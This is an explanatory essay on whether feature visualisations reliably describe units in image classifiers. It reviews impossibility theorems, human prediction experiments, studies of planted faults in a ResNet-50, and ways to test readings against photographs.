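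A decoder D is any rule that turns these four items into a prediction for every possible image. For example, someone who sees feathers in a visualisation and expects photographs of feathers to produce high activations is using a decoder. Geirhos and colleagues put no limit on how sophisticated the decoder may be, and they measure its error as the largest gap between the predicted and true values across all possible images.

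One decoder always guesses halfway between f_min and f_max. Proposition 1 states that its error is never more than half the range:

max over x of |f(x) − D(Φ(f))(x)| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

This decoder ignores what the two images look like, so a visualisation is only useful if some other decoder does better. Theorem 1 states that none is guaranteed to. For every decoder D and every function f in certain classes, the same class contains a function f′ with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

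max over x of |f′(x) − D(Φ(f′))(x)| ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

The theorem implies that the decoder fails on at least one function with exactly the same visualisation as f, though not necessarily on f itself. The user can't tell which of these functions they have.

Theorem 2 concerns an easier task, in which the user only has to say whether f(x) is closer to f_max or f_min. Unless f is constant, there is again a function f′ with the same visualisation for which the decoder gives the wrong answer on at least one image.

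### Two functions with the same extremes

The proof works with a single input value, so we can think of an image with one pixel. Suppose the user learns that f has its minimum of 0 at x = 0.2 and its maximum of 1 at x = 0.8. Two functions that fit this are

f₁(x) = [max(0, x − 0.5) − max(0, x − 0.8)] / 0.3

f₂(x) = [max(0, x − 0.2) − max(0, x − 0.5)] / 0.3

The first function, f₁, stays at 0 until x = 0.5, climbs to 1 at x = 0.8 and stays there. The second, f₂, starts climbing at x = 0.2, reaches 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. So at x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1.

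A decoder receives the same information for f₁ and f₂, so it has to make the same prediction for both. If it predicts 0.5 at x = 0.5, its error is 0.5 for each function. If it predicts 0.9, its error is only 0.1 for f₂ but 0.9 for f₁. No prediction has an error below 0.5 for both. In Theorem 2, the decoder has to predict whether the value at x = 0.5 is nearer the function's maximum or minimum, and either answer is wrong for one of the functions.

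Each function can be built from only two ReLUs, so both are neural networks. Both are also piecewise affine and never decrease, so this one pair proves the result for several classes of function. The result also extends to images with many pixels, for instance if each function depends only on one pixel whose value differs between the two extreme images.

### Flat stretches and single points

Both functions have flat stretches, so their extremes are not unique. f₁ is at its minimum from 0 to 0.5, and f₂ only from 0 to 0.2. A user who knew every point where the function is lowest could tell the two apart. The proof relies on the search returning the same point for both functions, even though many points are equally good.

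The measure of error also matters, because a decoder counts as failing even if it is badly wrong at only one point. A decoder that predicts the average of f₁ and f₂ has a largest error of 0.5, but its average error over the interval is 0.15, compared with 0.425 for always guessing 0.5. If f₁ and f₂ were the only possibilities, knowing the extremes would therefore greatly reduce the average error.

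A different pair of functions removes both problems. The first is 0.01 almost everywhere, with a narrow dip to 0 at x = 0.2 and a narrow spike to 1 at x = 0.8. The second is 0.99 almost everywhere, with a narrow dip to 0 and a small peak of 1 at the same two points. Each function now has one minimum and one maximum, in the same places as before. The two differ by 0.98 at nearly every point, so any decoder has an average error of about 0.49 or more on at least one of them. Both are piecewise affine, so neural networks can compute them. The conclusion of the published proof doesn't depend on the flat stretches it uses.

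Nearly flat stretches do occur in real networks. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) searched for images that look different but leave a network's confidence unchanged. They gradually change a photograph of one class towards a photograph of another. At each step they remove the part of the change that lies along the gradient, since to a first approximation only that part affects the confidence, and add a small correction to keep the confidence high. In one example, a ResNet-50's confidence in the class "goose" stayed high while the image turned into what people would call a Scottish terrier.

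They did this for every pairing of five photographs from five ImageNet classes, using an ordinary ResNet-50 and one trained on adversarial examples. The resulting images were almost indistinguishable from the target photographs. The network's confidence also stayed high along the straight line from the starting photograph to the result. An image that the network labels "goose" with near-maximal confidence therefore belongs to a huge connected set of such images, some of which look like dogs. These experiments measured confidence, which levels off near 100%, so the goose logit may vary much more over the same region. The dog-like images were also constructed deliberately, and ordinary photographs of terriers don't get high goose confidence.

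### From black boxes to straight lines

If the user knows that f belongs to a narrower class, fewer functions fit a given visualisation. Geirhos and colleagues considered ten levels of knowledge about f. The table's second column gives the error, as a share of the range f_max − f_min, that some function with the same visualisation must cause.

| What the user knows about f | Unavoidable error in the worst case | Can the user always tell which extreme f(x) is closer to? |
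|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | 1/2 | No |
| It is a neural network | 1/2 | No |
| It is a network trained on unknown data | 1/2 | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate L | 1/2, unless L is small | Only for small L |
| It is piecewise affine | 1/2 | No |
| It is monotonic | 1/2 | No |
| It is convex | At least 1/4 | No |
| It is affine, with several inputs | 1/2 for some positions of the extremes | No |
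| It is affine, with one input | 0 | Yes |
| It is constant | 0 | Yes |

The third row concerns empirical risk minimisation, the usual way of training a network, which looks for the function with the lowest average error on the training data. The class contains every network that is optimal for some set of data, with no restriction on the data. The proof that f₁ belongs to this class uses data in which an input x has the label 1 with probability f₁(x) and the label 0 otherwise. Training on such data would ideally produce f₁. The row therefore shows that knowing a network was trained doesn't help if we know nothing about the training data.

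A convex function never rises above the straight line between two points on its graph. Unless it is constant, its maximum is at one end of the interval, so let the minimum be 0 at x = 0.2 and the maximum 1 at x = 1. The proof compares a function that rises in a straight line from x = 0.2 to x = 1 with one that stays at 0 until x = 0.6 and then rises. At x = 0.6 their values are 0.5 and 0, so any single prediction is off by at least 0.25 for one of them. Geirhos and colleagues infer from this that convexity might reduce the worst-case error from 1/2 to 1/4. But the second function would still be convex if it stayed at 0 until x = 0.99. The first function is 0.9875 there, so the unavoidable error is about 0.49, and convexity barely improves the worst case.

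**Functions with a limited rate of change.** A function is L-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most L times the largest change in any pixel value. Theorem 4 shows that the error of 1/2 remains whenever

2(f_max − f_min) ≤ L · |x_max − x_min|

In the example with extremes at 0.2 and 0.8, this means an L of at least 3.33, which is the slope of f₁ and f₂ where they climb. L can't be below 1.67, because the function has to rise by 1 over a distance of 0.6. Between those two values, knowing L helps. If L = 2, the function has to climb almost steadily between its extremes, and a decoder that predicts the middle of the possible values is never wrong by more than 0.2. The printed theorem gives a lower bound of 0.4 for this case, which is twice what its supporting lemma allows. The user can also tell which extreme is closer, except when x is between 0.45 and 0.55.

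Useful image classifiers are far outside this range. If an adversarial change of at most 0.01 per pixel value can move a confidence from nearly 0 to nearly 1, L is close to 100 or higher. Training on adversarial examples should lower L, but not to 2. A network needs an L of almost 5 to classify two low-contrast photographs of different classes with near certainty if their pixel values never differ by more than 0.2.

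An affine function is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. With one input, its graph is a straight line, so the locations and values of its minimum and maximum determine it completely. With two inputs, they may not be enough. For example, if the minimum is 0 at (0, 1) and the maximum is 1 at (1, 0), the function could be x₁ or 1 − x₂, which equal 1 and 0 respectively at (1, 1).

The user can't always recover the function when its minimum is at (0, 0). For example, 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), but at (1, 0) they equal 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. The claim in the proof that the user can always recover the function in this case is therefore a mistake, but it doesn't affect the theorem.

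The image that maximises an affine function shows the sign of each pixel's weight but not its size. If pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, we maximise the function by setting every pixel with a positive weight to 1 and every pixel with a negative weight to 0. A pixel with a tiny positive weight, which barely affects the output, therefore looks the same as one with a large positive weight.

A constraint on the search can supply the missing information. If w is the list of weights and the search maximises

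w · x − λ‖x‖²

then the best image, before any clipping to the allowed range, is x = w/(2λ), a scaled copy of the weights. Erhan and colleagues found the same for first-layer units when they fixed the image's overall magnitude. Geirhos and colleagues note that adding such a penalty could make affine functions predictable even with bounded pixel values. A constraint can therefore make a picture more informative about the unit as well as more readable, although this argument covers only affine functions.

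### Worst cases and real networks

The theorems assume that the user has no idea which of the functions with a given visualisation is more likely, but real users do have some idea. Before seeing any visualisation, someone who examines the "feather" output of an ImageNet classifier would expect it to respond to feathers. In the idealised setting of the third row, knowing the exact distribution of the training data would determine the function wherever that data occurs, so the visualisation would be unnecessary there. Knowing the training data helps much less with hidden units, which have no labels.

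People can also predict the behaviour of some units from visualisations better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues reply that this is compatible with their theorems, since a person's way of reading pictures may happen to suit the unit. They compare this to a "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method is good at every possible problem. An observer who does well on some functions must do badly on others with the same visualisations, and they know of no way to tell in advance which kind of function a unit computes.

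The reply is logically correct, but the wrong answers may all be about functions that never occur. Suppose that nine out of ten trained units with the extremes in our example behave like f₂ and the rest like f₁. An observer who always answers "closer to the maximum" for x = 0.5 will be right 90% of the time. Theorem 2 still applies, because it only requires that the wrong answers exist. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) makes the same point about machine learning in general. It argues that real problems share a great deal of structure, which neural networks are well suited to, so no free lunch theorems needn't restrict learning in practice.

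Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case analysis. They defend it by arguing that the counterexamples are very simple functions, so nobody can dismiss them as contrived functions that training would never produce. They add that each counterexample can be extended to a large family of functions. This is a persuasive argument that a preference for simple functions wouldn't solve the user's problem, since f₁ and f₂ are equally simple. But it doesn't show that training on photographs produces both about equally often, and a function that is simple for one pixel may correspond to something very unusual in a network that processes whole images.

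A similar argument applies to other explanation methods. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that score each part of an input for its influence on one prediction. They proved that models can behave very differently and still receive the same scores, so for such models a test based on the scores alone does no better than random guessing. They also observe that any summary of a model will be shared by some other model, so it is unsurprising that two units can share a visualisation. The stronger part of Theorem 1 is that two such units can differ as much as their range allows.

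Seeing more images of the same kind doesn't remove the problem in the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two simple functions can share the same five or ten local maxima and still differ greatly elsewhere, even close to those maxima. They say the same is true of the photographs that most strongly activate a unit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls the general problem non-identifiability, meaning that the available evidence fits several explanations. Whether an explanation is identifiable depends on the model, the questions asked of it, the data, and the range of explanations considered. Someone who looks only at a function's maximum and minimum is asking just two questions about it, both about its most unusual inputs.

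Zhou and colleagues ask a different question, which in principle reveals much more. Instead of one best image, they want a whole distribution of images that excites the unit to a chosen average level while staying as close as possible to the distribution of natural images p(x). They show that this distribution is

q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z

where s(x) is the activation, β sets how strongly the distribution favours high activations, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging the formula gives

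s(x) = [log(q(x)/p(x)) + log Z] / β

so anyone who knew p, q and β exactly would know the activation for every natural image, up to a constant. For example, if β = 1 and image A is over-represented in q by 7.4 times as much as image B, the activation for A is higher by 2. A single maximum gives no such comparison. In practice a user sees only a few samples from q, and those come from an image generator that approximates p, so much of this advantage is lost.

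### What an average-case result would need

A useful average-case theorem would compare two predictions of a unit's activation, one made with the visualisation and one without it. If D₀ is the best prediction without the visualisation, the benefit of seeing it is

average of |f(x) − D₀(x)| − average of |f(x) − D(Φ(f))(x)|

The averages are taken over the units that training produces and the photographs we care about. Calculating them requires a probability for each function that a trained unit might compute. Geirhos and colleagues leave this problem open because solving it would take a detailed understanding of which models training produces from realistic data, and that understanding would settle some very large questions in learning theory.

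In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) studied the simpler case of functions that map lists of zeros and ones to a yes or no. They estimated how likely an untrained network is to express each function, and found that networks favoured simple functions strongly enough to offset the exponentially greater number of complex ones. By combining these probabilities with how well each function fitted the data, they accurately predicted what trained networks computed. No comparable result exists for the hidden units of an image classifier.

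Bayesian optimisation shows that a maximum can be informative once we have such probabilities. It is a family of methods for finding the highest point of an unknown function with few measurements. *Max-value Entropy Search for Efficient Bayesian Optimization* (2017) describes methods that choose the next measurement by how much information it should give about the location or the height of the maximum. On average, measuring f at some point tells us as much about the maximum as knowing the maximum tells us about f at that point. The amount depends entirely on the assumed probabilities, and the theorems of Geirhos and colleagues don't assume any.

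There are already guarantees for a related task that avoids the problem by measuring the unit on photographs. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider methods that pick the concept that best matches a unit from a fixed list. If both the unit and the concept give a yes or no for each image, their match can be measured as accuracy, the share of images on which they agree. With n randomly sampled images, a list of |C| concepts and probability at least 1 − δ, every measured accuracy is within

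√( log(2|C|/δ) / (2n) )

of its true value. For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.023. The concept with the highest measured accuracy is then at most 4.6 percentage points worse than the best one on the list.

The guarantee is possible because it concerns an average over images from a known source, whereas Theorem 1 concerns the single worst image. But the guarantee doesn't ensure that the concept describes the unit well. In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, a unit is active for 5% of images, and a rare concept is present in 0.1%. The two agree on 95.08% of images, mostly because the unit is usually inactive and the concept usually absent. Yet the concept is present in only 1.8% of the images that activate the unit. In another simulation, with a more common concept, the two agree on only slightly more images, 96%, but the concept is present in 60% of the images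 that activate the unit.

Researchers can also use experiments, rather than a theorem, to find out how well visualisations work on average. They can sample units from real networks, show people the visualisations and count how often those people correctly predict the units' activations for photographs. The sample replaces the unknown probabilities, so the result applies only to networks like those sampled.

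### Are more linear units easier to interpret?

In the table, the only functions that a user can always recover are constant functions and straight lines. Geirhos and colleagues took this to suggest that units that behave more like linear functions should be easier to interpret, and tested the idea on 84 units of Inception-V1. They took their measure of interpretability from *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), in which 30 people per unit used explanations to predict which images would excite the unit. A unit's score is the share of correct answers.

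To measure linearity, Geirhos and colleagues took the 20 photographs that most strongly activated each unit and ran a 512-step search from each one to raise the activation further. They recorded the angle between the gradients at successive steps. An affine function has the same gradient everywhere, so all the angles would be zero. Larger angles mean the direction that raises the activation fastest keeps changing.

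At the start of the search, units with smaller angles tended to have higher interpretability scores (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.001). Over all 512 steps, the correlation weakened to −0.13 and was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). A more global measure also showed no significant correlation with interpretability (0.02, p = 0.86). This measure was the average distance of the search path from a straight line between its first and last images, divided by the length of that line.

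Geirhos and colleagues call the result "very preliminary evidence", and it is weak even for that. They looked at many path lengths and two measures, and the p-value of 0.001 for the most favourable combination is not corrected for that choice. Depth in the network could also explain some of the correlation, if units in early layers are both more linear and easier to interpret. However, the first steps could plausibly be the only ones that matter, because the search starts from photographs and people were predicting responses to photographs. A unit's behaviour near photographs should therefore matter more than its behaviour hundreds of steps away.

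The link to the theorems is also looser than it seems. They guarantee recovery for affine functions of one input, but an image has many thousands of inputs, and even with several inputs an affine function can be unpredictable. They also don't imply that a slightly more linear unit should be slightly easier to predict. A stronger test would be to train networks that have the same architecture and similar accuracy but differ in how linear they are near photographs, and then compare how well people predict their units. Geirhos and colleagues suggest enforcing linearity through the architecture or a penalty during training.

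## Testing a reading with photographs and human predictions

The theorems about maxima do not settle how well visualisations describe units produced by ordinary training. Experiments can address this by asking people to predict how a unit will respond to photographs. This is a stricter test than recognising the class in a fooling image, because a reading such as "this unit detects feathers" has to yield predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

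If the unit responds specifically to feathers, photographs with feathers should excite it more than photographs without them. This prediction fails if feathers often fail to activate the unit, or if fur and ferns excite it just as strongly. Covering the feathers in a photograph should also lower the activation more than covering an equally large area of something else. Suppose a photograph of a peacock on a lawn gives the unit an activation of 8. If the activation drops to 3 when we cover part of the tail and to 7 when we cover an equal area of the lawn, the reading passes this second test. If the numbers are reversed, the unit responds mainly to the lawn. The reading could still have passed the first test, because peacocks in the dataset tend to stand on grass.

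A visualisation is useful only if people predict better with it than without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the difference explanation utility:

explanation utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

The second term can be well above the level of a coin toss, because people can often guess from general knowledge about photographs.

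### Picking the photograph that excites a unit

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) describe what they believed was the first test of how well people predict the activations of hidden units. They used channels of Inception-V1 and the visualisation method of Olah and colleagues. In each trial, a person saw two ImageNet photographs, one that activated the channel very strongly and one very weakly, and had to pick the strongly activating one. The screen also showed nine reference images with very high activations and nine with very low ones. These were either visualisations or other photographs. The researchers included the reference photographs as a simple baseline.

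The photographs worked better than the visualisations, which surprised the researchers. Ten people chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with visualisations. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without reference images, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance. A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and lay people. Choosing channels whose visualisations looked especially clear also made little difference.

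The visualisations were therefore informative, with an explanation utility of roughly 30 percentage points in the first experiment. But Borowski and colleagues designed the task to get the best possible performance, so that figure is closer to an upper limit than to what a user should expect.

Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, since people were predicting responses to photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of the method is to explain responses to natural images. That justifies using the task to compare how useful the images are, but the task doesn't show what people understood. If all nine reference photographs show birds on branches, a person can pick the new photograph of a bird on a branch without knowing whether the bird or the branch matters.

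People can also find the answer by elimination. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of each unit's ranking, which reveal little about what activates it. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, presumably by using the weakly activating photographs to rule out the wrong answer. With the proper reference photographs, accuracy was 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, but the transformer scores higher once these baselines are subtracted.

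Elimination doesn't explain why photographs did better than visualisations, though. When Borowski and colleagues showed a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, photographs still did better, by 73% to 64%.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues argued that feature visualisation separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely accompanies the cause. For a unit that responds to dogs' eyes, it might show the eyes without the face. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) by having people predict how a change to an image would affect a unit's activation.

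The researchers took photographs that strongly excite a channel of Inception-V1 and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a square of 90 × 90 pixels, about a sixth of the image. In one copy, the square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it lowered it least. People had to pick the copy that still excited the channel more. For example, someone who knew that a channel responds to eyes could pick the copy in which the eyes were visible.

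Five groups of 50 people, recruited online, did 18 trials each. One group saw nine visualisations, another saw nine photographs, and a third saw a mixture. A fourth saw photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. The fifth saw no reference images. The table compares the results with those of the earlier task.

| Task | Visualisations | Photographs | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|
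| Pick the more exciting photograph, 10 people | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| The same, 23 people | 72% | 91% | – |
| The same, with one reference image | 64% | 73% | – |
| Pick the better of two partly covered copies, 50 people per group | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

In the covering task, visualisations improved predictions by only about 7 percentage points, and neither the mixture nor the blurred photographs did better. Without reference images, people were right 60% of the time. The simple rule of always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden was right 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose hidden pixels varied least. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain these results, because two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

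This is good evidence against the claim that visualisations reveal causes that photographs leave unclear, though it doesn't show that they never do. A large square can hide both a dog's eyes and most of its face, and then knowing which of them matters doesn't help with the prediction. People also tended to do better when the two squares differed more in their effect on the activation.

The result may also depend on the method and the units. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the same kind of task for class outputs, with 174 people in four groups, one of which saw no visualisation. The type of visualisation significantly affected how likely people were to choose correctly. In a similar choice task run by Görgün and colleagues, VITAL's pictures did best.

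### Newer networks and automatic scores

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* applied the photograph-picking task to 767 units in nine networks. They ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to a network with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

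Photographs helped more than visualisations for every network where people tried both. The two vision transformers had no visualisations because the researchers knew of no generally accepted way to make them. Training a network on adversarial examples makes its visualisations more readable, and for a ResNet-50 it also made them substantially more useful for prediction, though photographs were still far more helpful.

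Testing people on every unit of a network would be very expensive. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the people with a program. It uses DreamSim, a measure of image similarity fitted to human judgements. For each of the two photographs q in a trial, the program calculates

s(q) = average similarity to the strongly activating references − average similarity to the weakly activating references

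The probability the program gives to the right answer increases with the correct photograph's lead. A unit's score is this probability averaged over 20 trials.

The scores closely matched the human results from the nine networks, with a correlation of 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across units. Noise in the human data limits the correlation across units to about 0.82. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel then used the program to choose new units in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, and tested 236 people on them. As predicted, people did better than usual on the units with the highest scores and worse on those with the lowest.

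They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. The network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. The scoring used photographs as references, so the results don't measure how informative visualisations are.

The program's success also shows that the task requires little understanding. The program compares whole images and never identifies which part of an image causes an activation. A high score means that the photographs a unit responds to most look like one another and unlike those it responds to least. That is useful, but it doesn't show whether the unit responds to birds or to branches.

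Colin and colleagues ran two tasks that people can't solve by elimination, using six vision transformers and 377 participants. The study tested features, which are combinations of units that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, finds in a layer's activations. Each person saw a MACO visualisation of a feature, nine photographs that excite it, and heatmaps showing where in those photographs it responds. In one task, people clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the median score ranged from 71 for DINOv2, a network trained without labels, to 86 for a ViT-B/16 trained on labelled images.

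In the other task, people described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, although their descriptions of those features agreed least. A viewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that their reading of a picture is right. Everyone saw the visualisation, the photographs and the heatmaps together, so we can't tell from the study how much each helped.

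### Finding planted faults

Visualisations could still be worth making if they help people find mistakes that photographs would miss. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50, each linking a trigger to a wrong class. A smiley sticker anywhere in an image made the network classify it as "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time, and a fork in a photograph made the network classify it as "cicada" 30.8% of the time. For other faults, the trigger was the style of the whole image, such as the texture of elephant skin.

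The researchers used each of nine methods to make ten pictures for each fault, and asked people to pick the trigger from eight options. They recruited 100 people per method and another 100 who saw the pictures from all nine methods. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best single method, people were right 49% of the time, or about 42% after correcting for guessing. People who saw all the pictures were the most accurate, but their lead was not statistically significant.

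Four of the nine methods were forms of feature visualisation, and their success depended on the encoding. There was no convincing sign that pictures made with the frequency encoding of Olah and colleagues helped. Visualisations of the class output were among the best methods when they used a CPPN encoding, the kind of encoding that produced the patterned fooling images of 2014. Visualising hidden units that strongly affect the class output was less helpful than visualising the output. None of the methods worked for the style faults.

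A class visualisation can easily miss a planted trigger, because the "cicada" output still responds to cicadas and a search for a high logit may simply produce a cicada. In a follow-up contest, Tagade and Rumbelow found that maximising the logit tended to hide the trigger behind ordinary features of the class, so they changed the objective to reward variety among the pictures (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*).

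One entry set a new record on the original 12 faults. The contest also included four secret faults, which entrants could look for by any means. Tagade and Rumbelow found three of them, and two other entries found all four. One of those two trained an image generator to make patches that cause the mistake. The other looked for words whose concepts affected the faulty network more than an ordinary one, a method that makes no pictures but needs a trustworthy network for comparison. Style faults remained unsolved.

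These results support using synthetic pictures to look for faults, but not relying on them to find every fault. Casper and colleagues warn that planted faults may be much easier to find than real ones, because training tends to link the trigger and the wrong answer very strongly. A real user also has no list of eight options to choose from. But a suspected trigger is easy to test. Someone who sees something like a fork in a picture for "cicada" can collect photographs with forks and count how often the network labels them "cicada".

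### What strongly activating photographs leave out

Photographs matched or beat visualisations in the prediction tasks, but they too are incomplete evidence. They show correlated content, so we can't determine from nine photographs of dogs whether a unit needs the whole face or only the eyes. They are also limited to what the dataset contains. If it has no photographs with smiley stickers, ranking its photographs won't reveal the "bullfrog" fault. Casper and colleagues consider this limitation the main reason to use synthetic images.

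The photographs that activate a unit most strongly also cover only the top of its activation range. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* tested how far people's understanding extends below the top, using two versions of ResNet-50. The reference images stayed the same, but people chose between less extreme photographs. The one that activated the unit more still came from around the 99th percentile of its activations, yet accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were visualisations.

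*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method that describes units in words, produced labels that fitted the top 0.1% of photographs well. Many photographs in the top 1% and 5% were only slightly related to their labels, although labels for simple properties such as colours fitted better.

The readings may still be right despite these findings. Each ImageNet class makes up about 0.1% of the photographs, so even a perfect detector for one class would run out of examples of that class well before the end of its top 1%. *CLIP-Dissect* acknowledges that its image collection contains few examples of each complex concept. A reading may be correct for strong activations and still not explain why the unit responds more to one of the remaining photographs than to another.

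*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) measures how a label's reliability changes with activation strength. For units labelled "faucet and flusher", 78.6% of the Google images that didn't match the label still produced some activation, but only 12.1% passed an activation threshold of 40%, and 1.9% passed a threshold of 60%. The label is therefore a reasonable guide to strong activations but a bad one to weak activations, which later layers may also use.

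Photographs that produce mid-range activations can also reveal mistakes in a reading. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a network that had learned a known bias. The bias showed up in photographs with mid-range activations but not in those that activated the output most strongly.

### Using pictures for hypotheses and photographs for tests

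Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses but not to confirm them. A picture of feathers, for example, can suggest that a unit responds to feathers, but it shouldn't count as confirmation. They also advise always combining visualisations with other methods, including photographs from a dataset, as Olah and colleagues had done earlier. However, a dishonest supplier could manipulate the photographs too.

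The experiments with people suggest that a researcher who sees feathers in a visualisation should also write down this reading and what would count against it. The researcher should then test the reading on photographs that were not used to form it. The photographs should cover the whole activation range and include things easily confused with feathers, such as fur, ferns and palm leaves. Photographs of birds with hardly any visible feathers would help distinguish a feather detector from a bird detector.

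The researcher should then cover or replace the feathers in some photographs and, for comparison, do the same to an equally large area elsewhere in each one. Trying several patch sizes and fillings would reduce the risk that the patch itself causes the change in response. For a class output, the logit is a better measure than the confidence, which also depends on the other classes.

Researchers can use these failures to revise the reading. If photographs with feathers excite the unit but covering the feathers barely changes its activation, the unit is probably responding to something that accompanies feathers. If the reading works for strong activations but not for moderate ones, researchers can still claim that a strong activation indicates feathers, but not that the unit responds only to feathers.

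Researchers should also publish failures, because the choice of units can decide how good a method looks. In the tests by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, the 42 highest-scoring units in each network averaged 0.99, while the 42 lowest-scoring averaged 0.63 in GoogLeNet and 0.59 in the ResNet-50. People's accuracy was close to these scores. Publishing only the highest-scoring units could make a method look almost perfect, even though it was little better than guessing for other units in the same network. Researchers should therefore choose units at random and report how many readings failed, along with the units for which nobody could suggest a reading.
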